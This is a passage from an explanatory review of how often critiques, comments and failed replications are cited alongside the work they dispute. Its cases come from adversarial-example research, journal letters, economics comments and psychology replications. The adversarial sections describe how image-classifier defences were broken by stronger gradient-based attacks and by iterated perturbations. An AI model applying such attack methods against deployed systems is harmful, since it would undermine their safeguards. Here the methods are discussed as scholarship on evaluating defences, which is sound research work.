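The new model again learned something about ordinary pictures from the standard alterations, though less than in the original experiment. It learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's alterations. With those, it learned to match the visible content to the swapped labels, and so gave 75.9% of test pictures the corresponding wrong label.

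Nakkiran also built a toy problem with no hidden patterns to exploit. Every image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Changes of 0.01 could fool a standard network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels. When he stopped training early, the network was robust, so its weakness came from overfitting.

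Nakkiran concluded that both accounts are true and that the type of adversarial example depends on how one looks for it. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing bugs would not remove them all. They also took his result as support for their theory that alterations fool many models when those models share the same hidden features, because alterations that fooled only one model had taught a new model nothing.

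The reply therefore qualified the claim but did not refute it. It did refute the stronger claim suggested by the original title, a reading the paper had encouraged by calling vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to predictive features. Nakkiran went further in one objection, arguing that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous because every dataset has such features under it. Ilyas and colleagues concede in the revised paper that the definition does not fully capture the intuitive idea, and rely more on the experiments.

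### What the 2% figure can show

Schaeffer and colleagues report that Nakkiran's reply has 2% of the original's citations, a citation ratio of about 50. They don't say which database they used or when they counted. If the figure is right, at most about one in fifty works that cite the original also cite the reply. The reply came out only three months after the original, so its age explains very little of the gap.

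The way Distill published the discussion may explain more. The comments and the authors' response are separate articles with their own DOIs, alongside a main discussion article, so citing the discussion as a whole adds nothing to Nakkiran's citation count. The revised version of the original paper also mentions his result in a footnote on its second page and says that adversarial examples may have other causes, so its readers can learn of the qualification without opening his comment.

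An author who cites Ilyas and colleagues for the existence of useful features that people cannot see need not mention Nakkiran's reply. An author who says that adversarial examples in general are features should cite the reply or at least state the qualification. Recent papers were not checked by hand for this case, so it is unclear how many authors make the stronger claim. Researchers still debate what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition, the same idea that motivated sparse autoencoders.

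### Defensive distillation and a critique that overtook it

The pattern reverses for research on defences. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities instead of plain labels. It appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but those attacks had failed because they were weak. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested the defence with stronger attacks and found that it did not make networks significantly more robust.

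TU Berlin's *Security Papers from the 2010s* lists Google Scholar counts for both papers, taken about a month apart. It also compares each paper with the average security paper from the same year, which adjusts for age.

| Paper | Conference year | Google Scholar citations | Compared with that year's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (target) | 2016 | 4,206 (July 2025) | 24 times |
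| Carlini and Wagner (critique) | 2017 | 11,403 (June 2025) | 73 times |

The critique has 2.7 times as many citations as the target (a citation ratio of 0.37), even though it is younger. Adjusting for age raises the multiple to about 3.

The critique was also still gaining citations quickly. It had 9,843 in September 2024, according to an earlier edition of the ranking, *Top-100 Security Papers*, and gained 1,560 more in the next nine months. MagNet, a 2017 defence that Carlini and Wagner criticised in a separate paper, had 1,556 in total by May 2025.

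These counts have limits. According to *Influential Security Papers*, the ranking's main page, software collected them automatically and updated them about every two months. The page carried a notice that the service would end in September 2025 because Google Scholar had begun to block automated collection. This will make similar pairs of counts harder to find.

The totals also set no upper limit on the co-citation rate here, because the critique has more citations than its target. The share of papers citing defensive distillation that also cite the critique could be anywhere from very low to 100%.

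Many of the 11,403 citations probably have nothing to do with distillation. Carlini writes in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022) that people sometimes read the original paper as an introduction to the field. He thinks its main contribution was the advice to test every defence with the standard optimisation method that researchers use to train networks, instead of improvised tricks. He attributes its success mostly to luck and timing, and calls citations "a terrible metric of impact" because the paper has more of them than work that changed cryptography.

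The first conference to review the paper rejected it. Reviewers complained that it had "no real insights" and offered no systematic way to measure robustness, though later researchers used it mostly for measuring robustness. Carlini also admits that the paper ignored research on the subject from before 2014 because he had not read it. This is direct evidence that an author can leave out relevant work without having judged it unimportant.

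### Nine defences and one critique

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Many tests of robustness use gradients, the rates of change that saliency maps display, to search for small changes to an input that would fool a model. Seven of the nine defences made the gradients uninformative, so the tests missed harmful changes that still existed. Six of the seven failed completely and the other failed in part, under the conditions their own inventors had set.

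The March 2026 edition of Paper Digest ranks this critique third among papers from ICML 2018, which shows that it is prominent. But there appear to be no citation counts for it and the nine defences taken from the same database at the same time, so it is unknown whether the critique has overtaken any of them in citations.

Such counts would also need careful reading because a paper about any of the nine defences has a reason to cite the critique. The critique could easily have more citations than any single defence but fewer than all nine combined. Carlini and Wagner's paper raises the same problem because it is relevant to every later defence.

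### A critique with an error of its own

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* proposed a defence that gives a network noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines what several of its layers compute. That November, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust and that they had reduced its accuracy to near zero.

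Stanislav Fort tried to reproduce the attack and got inconsistent results, so he read the critics' code. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains the mistake. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its change within 8/255 but measured it from the image the previous round had altered rather than from the original.

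| Round | Largest change from the original image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8/255 |
| 2 | about 15.8/255 |
| 3 | about 23.6/255 |
| 4 | about 30.5/255 |
| 20 | up to 160/255 |

By the later rounds, the changes were obvious in the picture. The critics acknowledged the error in December, within three weeks of posting their paper, and corrected it. In the corrected version, the defence's robust accuracy is 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 categories.

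The main criticism still holds after the correction, because these figures are far below what the inventors had claimed. But the correction withdraws the claim that the defence offers almost no protection. Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a figure he calls preliminary. He is defending his own work, and his result does not contradict his critics' because he tested a stronger version of the defence than they did.

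He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. He showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house that the model had classified as a road, and most people called it a road too. Two pictures and a short list of possible answers are weak evidence, but they raise a fair question about whether changes within the usual limit always leave the true answer unchanged.

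Two of the four critics, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, were among the most experienced people at testing defences. Their record made the first version easy to believe, but that version was wrong about the size of the effect. Anyone who cites a critique should say what it found and check for a later version. The citation count doesn't separate references to the withdrawn figure from references to the corrected one, because both versions have the same title and entry.

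### What the well-cited critiques gave their readers

The most cited critiques in this field reported failures and also supplied methods that other researchers could reuse. The abstract of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* expresses the hope that later researchers will use its attacks as a benchmark for new defences. Anyone who does so has to cite the paper, even if they have no interest in distillation. Athalye and colleagues described signs that a robustness test is misleading, which others could look for in their own results. The best-known critique of saliency maps likewise provided a reusable randomisation test.

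Nakkiran's reply settled a question about what adversarial examples are, but it gave later researchers less to use. Someone building a defence does not need to repeat its experiment of training a network on black and white squares. This is probably one reason for its low citation count, along with its publication as a comment and the original authors' quick agreement.

A rough comparison of three critiques that Nicholas Carlini co-wrote suggests the same thing. Academic Influence's *Nicholas Carlini* lists their citation counts. It gives no date or database for the counts, but all three come from the same list.

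| Critique | Year | Subject | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* | 2016 | one defence | 298 |
| *Adversarial Example Defense: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* | 2017 | combinations of defences | 337 |
| *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | 2020 | thirteen defences | 539 |

The 2016 paper is a short note with the same target and authors as the critique that now has more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar. The note has far fewer citations, and although the two counts come from different sources, that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The authors' reputation cannot explain it either. The note reported on one defence, while the longer paper supplied a general test. The 2020 paper is the most recent of the three but has the most citations. It also covers the most defences, so its method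 may not be the only reason it is cited more.

People can use even a heavily cited method badly. For that 2020 paper, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences whose inventors had already tried to test them with attacks designed for each one, as earlier critiques recommended, and all thirteen still failed. The researchers thought the earlier critiques were partly to blame, because they had concentrated on showing that a defence failed and had said too little about how to test for failure.

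Four years later, a leading security conference accepted another defence that did not follow the published guidance. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, traced the defence's apparent success to a bug in the evaluation code. After he changed one line, the model's accuracy fell to 0%.

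## Critical letters and comments in scientific journals

Most of the AI critiques described so far appeared as conference papers, preprints or web posts, which databases do not systematically link to the work they dispute. Many scientific journals publish criticism as short letters or comments, each about one named paper and often followed by a reply from that paper's authors. Researchers can therefore match thousands of these critiques to their targets and calculate the co-citation rates that are missing for the AI cases.

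### Which papers attract letters

The largest such study is by Chen and colleagues. They collected 238 critical letters from *Nature*, 480 from *Science*, 595 from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and 1,831 from the physics journals of the American Physical Society (APS). They excluded criticised papers that were later retracted, as well as two leading medical journals, where only a minority of letters criticise original research.

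One of the researchers read 214 recent letters from the three general journals and counted a letter as critical if it cast doubt on at least one factual claim in its target. According to the study's supplement, 95% of the letters in *Science*, 90% in *Nature* and 75% in PNAS met this test, although the main text gives 65% for PNAS. About two thirds of the letters in *Nature* and *Science* contained new evidence, such as a reanalysis of the data, compared with 38% in PNAS. Most of the letters were therefore serious, but this check could not establish whether they were right.

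The papers that letters criticised were already popular. If the papers had been chosen at random, they would on average have been at the 50th percentile of their journal for early citations. In PNAS the average was the 67.7th percentile. The lowest average was 54.2, in *Physical Review Letters*, the best known of the APS journals. Chen and colleagues think the main reason is that popular papers have more readers who might notice a mistake. Editors may also prefer to print letters about famous papers, but there were no data on rejected letters to test this. In either case, the citation ratio is high partly because it compares a short letter with an unusually popular paper.

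### Whether criticism slows a paper's citations

Chen and colleagues compared each of these popular papers with an equally popular matched control to see whether letters reduced their citations. Suppose a target has 10 citations when the letter appears and 40 three years later. If its control also goes from 10 to 40, the letter seems to have had no effect. If the control reaches 50, the letter may have reduced the target's citations by 10.

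Citation growth did not differ significantly between criticised papers and their controls in *Nature*, *Science*, PNAS or *Physical Review Letters*. In the remaining APS journals, citations to criticised papers grew slightly more than citations to their controls, but this result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing several groups at once. In three of the journals, citations to papers criticised in the year they came out grew more slowly than expected, which may be due to chance.

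These results do not rule out a real loss of citations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match papers on how provocative they were, and a provocative paper might have been cited more than its control if nobody had criticised it. Three years may also be too short to detect a loss, since the small decline that Catalini and colleagues found in immunology appeared only after eight.

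The pattern is similar in economics. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, examined all 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* (AER), one of the field's top journals, published between 2010 and 2020. In 46 cases (82%), the original paper had more citations per year after the comment than before it. The researchers relied mainly on graphs, which would reveal a collapse in citations but could miss a modest loss. When they ran a statistical test on 40 of the originals, citation growth had slowed significantly for 23 and turned into a decline for five. Growth often slows as a paper ages, so this is only weak evidence that the comments had an effect. Citations to the 20 most cited originals followed paths similar to those of other papers from the same issues.

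### How often papers cite both

For the three general journals, about 10% of the papers that cited a criticized paper in the first years after the letter appeared also cited the letter, compared with about 15% for the APS journals. Both rates then fell. Chen and colleagues chose prominent journals where criticism should be easy to see, so the rates may well be lower elsewhere.

The AER comments averaged 7 citations a year and the originals 74 over the same period, according to Google Scholar in February 2022, a citation ratio of about 10.6. Ankel-Peters and colleagues use "citation ratio" for the inverse, the comment's citations divided by the original's, and report an average of 14%. The inverse of 14% is about 7 rather than 10.6 because their average weights all 56 debates equally, while a few famous originals dominate the figure of 74. The published version of 2025 has the same figures,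 as quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *The disturbing lack of impact of comments and replications of economics research* (2025). No comment had more than 40% of its original's citations, whereas Carlini and Wagner's critique of defensive distillation overtook the paper it challenged.

Ankel-Peters and colleagues found 205 references to the originals in the AER and two respected review journals from the same publisher. Only 41 of them (20%) came with a citation to the comment, so careless citing in minor journals does not explain the gap.

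Chen and colleagues think that most citing authors never see the letter. To test this, they ranked the papers citing each target by how similar their titles were to the target's, as measured by a language model. If topic made no difference, the papers that also cited the letter would rank at the 50th percentile on average. The actual averages were 59.3 for *Nature*, 58.9 for *Science* and 57.5 for PNAS, and the effect was weaker in the APS journals. Researchers close to the topic are therefore somewhat more likely to cite the critique. This supports the suspicion from the saliency case that people in distant fields know less about the objections to a method.

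But the effect is modest and has another possible explanation. Papers on the same topic are more likely to rely on the disputed claim, so their authors have more reason to mention the letter than authors in distant fields, who may cite the target only as background.

The economics data also show that people omit critiques they know about. The AER asks original authors to review any comment on their paper, so they almost certainly know about it. After the comments appeared, 68 of the 117 original authors cited their own criticised papers again, in 190 new papers. Only 22 of these (12%) cited the comment. Original authors have an obvious motive to leave the comment out, so their behaviour is weak evidence of why other people do, but it does show that making comments more visible would not solve the whole problem. The AER has since begun to link to new comments from the original paper's web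 page.

### Whether the critics were right

Low co-citation rates would matter less if most comments were wrong or trivial. Ankel-Peters and colleagues therefore read all 56 debates and judged whether people who cite the original should always, sometimes or never cite the comment too. They also asked the authors on both sides. The gap remained when they dropped the comments rated "never". Most of the comments that the original authors thought worth citing at least sometimes still had about a tenth of the original's citations or fewer.

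Of the 209 authors contacted for the survey, 119 replied. Critics and original authors often disagreed, sometimes drastically, about how much of the original contribution still stood. Ankel-Peters and colleagues tended to side with the critics on whether to cite a comment, but admitted that as neutral readers they often found the debates confusing. The economist Tyler Cowen is more confident in the critics, arguing in Marginal Revolution's *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (2023) that a critical comment in the AER is very likely to be correct because it is so hard to get one published there.

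One prominent debate concerns a 2001 paper in which Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that good institutions make countries richer. They used death rates among early European colonists as evidence, reasoning that where fewer colonists died, more settled and set up institutions that lasted. In a 2012 comment, David Albouy pointed out that the death rates for 36 of the 64 countries were borrowed from other countries. When he dropped those countries and made other corrections, the link between death rates and institutions was no longer statistically significant in most of his tests. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that his result depended largely on one outlier, Gambia.

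Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, asked 352 experts which side they agreed with more. About 51% leaned towards Albouy, 38% towards the original paper, and 11% were neutral. Only about 10% of those on the main invitation list took part, and critics of the original may have been more willing to respond. Still, the result doesn't fit Cowen's view that a published comment is probably right, at least in other economists' judgment.

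The experts also knew the comment much less well than the original, though most had been invited because they had cited one of the papers in the debate. When the researchers searched Scopus in October 2023 for people to invite, they found 2,493 corresponding authors who had cited the original and 58 who had cited the comment. These are counts of authors rather than papers, so they don't give a citation ratio. About half of these experts lean towards Albouy's comment, so an author who uses the 2001 estimate as settled evidence should mention the comment, whoever turns out to be right.

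### Critiques cited as support

As the example of the Hawthorne effect showed, a citation to a critique does not always pass on the criticism. Letrud and Hernes counted separately how authors used each of the three critiques:

| Critique | Affirmed the effect | Neutral | Negative | Cited the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
| Jones, 1992 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
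| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |
| Total | 468 | 105 | 40 | 404 |

This usually happens in a passing remark about method. A researcher writes that a study was designed to avoid the Hawthorne effect and cites a critique of the effect because its title contains "Hawthorne". A reader of the new study will assume that the cited article confirms the effect. Letrud and Hernes suspect that many researchers who cite a critique this way had not read it or had misunderstood it.

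The share of affirming articles that misused the critique was 96% for Franke and Kaul, 92% for Wickström and Bendix, and 58% for Jones. Jones's share may be lower because his critique was the bluntest. His title asks whether there was a Hawthorne effect, and he concludes that the factory data contain little or no evidence of one. Franke and Kaul dealt with the effect only briefly in a statistical study of the same factory, and Wickström and Bendix argued partly that the term was too vague to be useful. It seems likely that a blunter critique is harder to misuse, but three papers are too few to show this.

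Because of this kind of misuse, citation counts overstate how widely a criticism has spread. The three critiques of the Hawthorne effect received 613 citations, but only 40 of the citing articles (6.5%) rejected the effect. Using all 613 to calculate a citation ratio would make the criticism look about 15 times as widespread as it was. The co-citation rates for letters may also overstate criticism, because Chen and colleagues did not check how each paper used the letter. If two thirds of those papers cited the letter as support for the claim it disputed, as in the Hawthorne case, a co-citation rate of 10% would mean that only about 3% of the papers citing the target used the letter in any other way.

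The true figure for letters is probably much better. The titles of letters in *Science* and the APS journals begin with "Comment on", which makes them hard to mistake for support. The Hawthorne effect is also an extreme case, because it was familiar long before these critiques appeared.

### How rarely citations criticise

Outright criticism is rare in citations of any kind. Catalini and colleagues counted a citation as negative if it reported a failure to replicate a result, an inconsistency or a disagreement. They found that 2.4% of citations were negative in immunology and 1.7% in a small sample of mathematics papers. But 31% of the immunology articles contained at least one negative citation, while only 7.1% of the papers they cited ever received one.

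Negative citations were more likely when the citing paper was also in immunology, and when the two papers' authors had collaborated or shared a collaborator. This is consistent with the finding that papers on similar topics cite letters more often. Negative citations were less likely when the authors were based within 150 miles of each other, perhaps because they raised their objections in person or wanted to stay on good terms.

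The nearest figures for AI come from *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing. A language model classified the citations and labelled 19% of them "contrasting". This category is much broader than Catalini's because it includes any competing method that a paper claims to improve on, even if the paper disputes nothing the method's inventors said. The 19% therefore does not show that AI researchers are more critical than immunologists.

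Liu and colleagues also removed each citing sentence and asked six language models to replace it, using real references. All six wrote a smaller share of contrasting citations than the human authors, between 10.7% and 17.2%. The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of the contrasting sentences with supporting ones. They also preferred older papers with more citations, which would put most critiques at a disadvantage.

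The models received little more than the neighbouring sentences and the paper's title, and some, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, were already old. An author who gives a current model the full draft may get better results. But if researchers let models choose references with little checking, critiques will probably be cited even less.

### One critique of 79 papers

A letter disputes one paper, but some critiques identify the same mistake in many papers. In 2011, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that 79 of 157 neuroscience articles contained a basic statistical error, which was to conclude that two effects differed because one was statistically significant and the other was not.

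*Significant Error* (Cor and Sood, 2022) repeats a standard example of why two effects don't necessarily differ when one is statistically significant and the other is not. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is significant, at 2.5 standard errors from zero, and the second is not, at only 1. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. That is barely more than one standard error from zero, so the data do not show that the effects differ.

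Nieuwenhuis's group judged that the error could have serious consequences in about two thirds of the 79 articles. Cor and Sood tested whether citations to the 79 fell after the critique, using the articles without the error as a comparison group. Their model implies the following average citations per year, with "after" starting one year after the critique:

| Articles | Before | After | Change |
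|---|---|---|---|
| Without the error | 9.5 | 16.7 | +7.2 |
| With the error | 11.0 | 21.3 | +10.3 |

Citations to the articles with the error rose by about 3 a year more than citations to the others. When the comparison started later, three years after the critique, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cor and Sood suggest that researchers often look for evidence that two effects differ, which would make articles claiming such a difference attractive to cite. The critique probably did not cause the extra growth, but there is no sign that it reduced citations.

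Cor and Sood also randomly sampled 100 articles that cited one of the 79, and 97 of the sampled articles were usable. Only one mentioned any problem with the work it cited, and it referred to the 2011 critique. This 1% is far below the 10% to 15% for letters, though the two figures are not quite comparable because Cor and Sood required the citing article to note a concern, while Chen and colleagues only required it to cite the letter.

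A general critique may be easier to miss because readers have to connect it to a particular paper themselves. Someone who looks up one of the 79 articles would need to know about the error and check the statistics for it. Its citation count is also a poor guide to its effect, since people could cite the critique often in discussions of statistics without applying it to the papers that made the mistake.

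## Failed replications in psychology, economics and medicine

Unlike a critical letter, which usually disputes an existing study, a replication repeats the study and adds new data. Because replications can succeed or fail, researchers can check whether papers that failed one lost citations relative to papers that passed, a comparison that was missing for letters.

### Four findings that large replications contradicted

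Hardwicke and colleagues followed four well-known findings in psychology. Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just used it do worse on the next task requiring it. Facial feedback is the idea that people's expressions affect their feelings, so smiling might make a cartoon seem funnier. The other two are priming effects, in which a brief reminder of money or of the American flag supposedly shifts people's attitudes.

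Many laboratories took part in each replication. They registered their plans in advance and tested between 23 and 211 times as many people as the original studies.

| Original study | Participants | Participants in the replication | Original effect | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion, 1998 | 67 | 2,141 | 2.05 | 0.04 |
| Ego depletion, 2014 | 26 | 2,141 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
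| Facial feedback, 1988 | 92 | 2,124 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Money priming | 30 | 6,333 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Flag priming | 70 | 4,896 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The effects are in standard deviations, except for facial feedback, where they are differences in average ratings. Ego depletion appears twice because the replicators wanted to test the classic 1998 study but used a modified, computer-based task from 2014.

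Hardwicke and colleagues then read 604 articles that cited one of the five originals, from the year before each replication to the end of 2019, excluding the replication year. For the 1998 study, which had 1,974 citations in Web of Science, they read a random sample of 40% of the articles from those years. The two most cited originals fared quite differently:

| Measure | Ego depletion, 1998 | Facial feedback |
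|---|---|---|
| Citations in 2015 | 191 | 56 |
| Citations in 2019 | 199 | 41 |
| Favourable citations before the replication | 79% | 88% |
| Favourable citations after it | 77% | 78% |
| Citing articles that also cited the replication, at first | 20% | 13% |
| The same share in 2019 | 18% | 41% |

The replication hardly changed how people cited the 1998 study of ego depletion. No more than 7% of the 1998 study's citations were unfavourable in any later year. Citations to the facial feedback study fell by about a quarter, while citations to other papers from the same journal and year kept rising. By 2019, 40% of the articles citing the facial feedback study also cited its replication, compared with 10% to 15% for critical letters. Most citations to the facial feedback study were still favourable.

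One possible excuse for citing the 1998 study without its replication is that the replication did not repeat the study's procedure. That might be a reason to discount the replication, but not to leave it out. The replicators did use the 2014 study's task, and more than 88% of articles citing that study also cited the replication. However, the 2014 study had only 36 citations in all, and some authors who cited it may have found it through the replication. For the two priming studies, the co-citation rate never exceeded 50%.

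### Authors who knew of the replication and kept the claim

An author who cites a failed replication can still defend the original finding. Of the 127 articles that cited both an original study and its replication, 60 cited the original favourably. Of those 60, 31 explained why they favoured it despite the replication, and 29 did not.

Hardwicke and colleagues found 58 counterarguments, including some in articles that did not cite the original favourably. In 45 of them, the author argued that the replication had used a different method or that the effect appears only under certain conditions. In another 11, the author cited other studies that supported the effect, and in two, the author questioned the replicators' skill. An argument about method is easy to make because two studies always differ in some way, but it is much more convincing if the author tests whether the difference matters.

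Most of the defenders were not protecting their own work. Of the 45 articles with counterarguments, only three had an original author among their writers and nine had a past collaborator of an original first author, though name matching may have missed a few others. In 25 of the articles, the authors had collected new data, but not necessarily to test their counterargument.

The replications were also cited for reasons unrelated to the findings they contradicted. The ego depletion replication had 258 citations by the end of 2019, but only 136 of the citing articles in the researchers' data also cited the 1998 study. The facial feedback replication had 80 citations, and 36 of the citing articles also cited the original study. Some authors probably cited the replications as early examples of large collaborative studies. A replication's citation count therefore overstates how often its result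 appears alongside the original claim, and the same can be true of a popular critique of an AI method.

### Comparing failures with successes

Four cases are too few to show what usually happens. Several larger studies use the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, in which a group of laboratories repeated about 100 experiments published in 2008. The group reported in 2015 that little more than a third of the replications had succeeded.

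Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, examined citations to 98 of the original articles. Compared with successful replications, failed ones reduced citations by 5% to 9% on average, a drop not statistically distinguishable from zero. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, studied 95 replications from the same project and also found little evidence that citations had adjusted. The result held across different definitions of a successful replication and different comparison groups. Because the two studies cover almost the same papers, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

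Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the original studies von Hippel examined also cited the replication. A single report covered all the experiments, so its title did not identify the papers that had failed to replicate. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler write in *Did you know this study was replicated?* that anyone checking whether a study has been replicated may have to search the supplementary files of more than 20 large projects. The facial feedback study had its own replication report, which may be one reason its co-citation rate was much higher.

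Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, combined 41 papers from the psychology project with 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more Google Scholar citations than those that succeeded. In psychology alone, the gap was small and not statistically significant. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting, but could not test this.

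They also tested whether the gap changed after the replications came out. If failing to replicate had reduced a paper's citations, the gap should have narrowed. It started at about 15 citations a year and narrowed by about 1.2, with a standard error of 0.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly wider gap to one that narrowed by about 3 citations a year.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then checked around 2,000 later citations of the failed papers, and 12% acknowledged the failure. This is higher than von Hippel's 3% partly because they counted any mention of a failed replication or mixed evidence, whether or not the author cited the project's report. So citations to that report slightly undercount the authors who knew of the problem, but those authors were still a small minority.

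### Whether unreliable papers attract more citations

*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (Raff, 2022) challenges the claim that papers that fail to replicate are cited more. Raff ran six versions of the analysis, and none supported the claim. He found no clear relationship using Google Scholar counts, but papers that replicated had significantly more citations in Semantic Scholar, even though the two databases' yearly counts were closely correlated.

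Raff objected that the original analysis used a Poisson model, in which the variance of the counts equals their average. The average was 438 citations, which implies a standard deviation of about 21. The actual standard deviation was about 710, a serious mismatch, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had used robust standard errors, which are designed to allow for it. They had also adjusted for which project each paper came from.

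The two analyses also covered different papers. Raff used 139 replications because he could not work out how the other researchers had arrived at 80. They explain in their paper that they used the studies whose outcomes experts had bet on in advance. The researchers report similar results when they add the rest of the psychology project, so the choice of papers may not explain the whole disagreement.

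Raff then modelled each field separately, following citations year by year, and found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. So whether unreliable papers attract more citations from the start remains unsettled. Whether researchers respond to a failed replication is a separate question, and a paper can be popular for years before anyone tests it.

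### Matching economics papers year by year

Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, collected 204 economics papers that each had one published replication. They relied on the replicators' own verdicts, which were negative for 111 papers, positive for 41 and mixed for 52. For each paper, they then looked for control papers from the same year and field with nearly the same citation history before the replication.

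In their example, a replicated paper received 2, 5 and 8 citations in three successive years. Two possible controls have the same total, but one is a closer match:

| Paper | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Sum of yearly differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated paper | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | – |
| Candidate A | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Candidate B | 2 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

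Under their strictest rule, the differences could add up to no more than 1, so neither candidate would qualify. A second rule allowed a total difference of about 10% of the replicated paper's citations, rounded up, which is 2 here, so B qualifies. The loosest rule allowed about 20%, which rounds up to 4, so both qualify. If only total citations were matched, A and B would have counted as equally good matches, although A's citations were growing faster.

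Coupé and Reed compared each paper's citations after its replication with those of its controls, then compared this difference between papers with negative verdicts and the rest. If papers with negative verdicts received 3 more citations a year than their controls, and papers with positive or mixed replications received 4 more than theirs, the estimated effect of a negative verdict would be −1 citation a year. This method removes the effect of any publicity that replications bring regardless of their results.

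They found no sign of a citation penalty. In their preferred analysis, the yearly estimates under the two stricter rules ranged from about 0.4 fewer citations to 1.7 more. Following the papers for five years instead of three did not change the conclusion. This agrees with the evidence on comments in the *American Economic Review*, and their method is much stronger than the one used there.

However, Coupé and Reed calculated that their study would probably have detected a loss of 2 citations a year but could easily have missed a loss of 1. For a paper that gets 5 citations a year, a fall of 14% is only 0.7 citations. Close matches were also hard to find for well-cited papers. The strictest matching rule kept only 74 of the 204 papers, and half of those had six citations or fewer when the replication appeared. The result is therefore good evidence against a collapse in citations to little-known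 papers, but weak evidence about famous ones.

Replicated papers as a whole received between 0.5 and 2 more citations a year than their controls. The replications may have drawn attention to the original papers, or replicators may have chosen papers that were about to become more popular anyway. If the replications did draw attention to the originals, at least some people were reading the replications.

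### The study that found a decline

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, which studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. With no comparison group, they estimated how citations to these papers normally rose and fell with age, then tested whether citations were lower after the failed replication. Their model predicted an average of 20.82 citations with the failure and 24.09 without it, a decline of 14%.

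The decline grew with time. The coefficients in their paper imply roughly the following falls, depending on how they set up the model:

| Version of the model | First year after the failure | Fourth year after |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, using logarithms of citation counts | 21% | 41% |
| Model of the raw citation counts | 12% | 27% |
| Logarithms, relative to each paper's own average | 3% | 16% |

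The declines in the main model are all larger than 14%, probably because the 14% is an average over the whole period, including the years before the failed replication. In all three versions, the decline in citations grows over time, but its size differs considerably between them.

The larger sample in Clark and colleagues' study might explain this result, but their follow-up was not really longer than in the other studies. They followed papers for 14 years after publication, not after the failed replication. On average, the papers appeared in 2007 and failed to replicate in 2017, so the data contain about five yearly counts per paper after the failure. Coupé and Reed followed papers for three to five years, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had about four years of data after the psychology project.

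The larger sample helps. The psychology project produced only about 60 failures, so a real loss of 5% to 9% could easily fail to reach statistical significance. But sample size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Clark and colleagues calculated that 30 papers would usually be enough for their method to detect the growing decline, though a comparison with successful replications needs more because the successes add their own random variation.

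The lack of a comparison group probably matters too. During the 2010s, psychologists became more sceptical of small studies, which could have reduced citations to these papers even if nobody had repeated them. Such shared changes can be large. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, papers that failed to replicate received about 9 fewer citations a year after the replication projects than a straight-line trend predicted, but papers that replicated received about 8 fewer. A study of the failures alone might have attributed the whole drop to the replications. Clark and colleagues allowed for ageing better, with a curve instead of a straight line, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes.

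The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Von Hippel also estimates a decline, and its size fits the most cautious version of Clark's model, though not the main one. None of the null results rules out a modest loss. The most likely explanation is that a failed replication reduces a psychology paper's citations by perhaps a tenth over the next few years, and that the larger estimates include losses with other causes. The economics data show no such loss, but one of that size would probably not have been detected.

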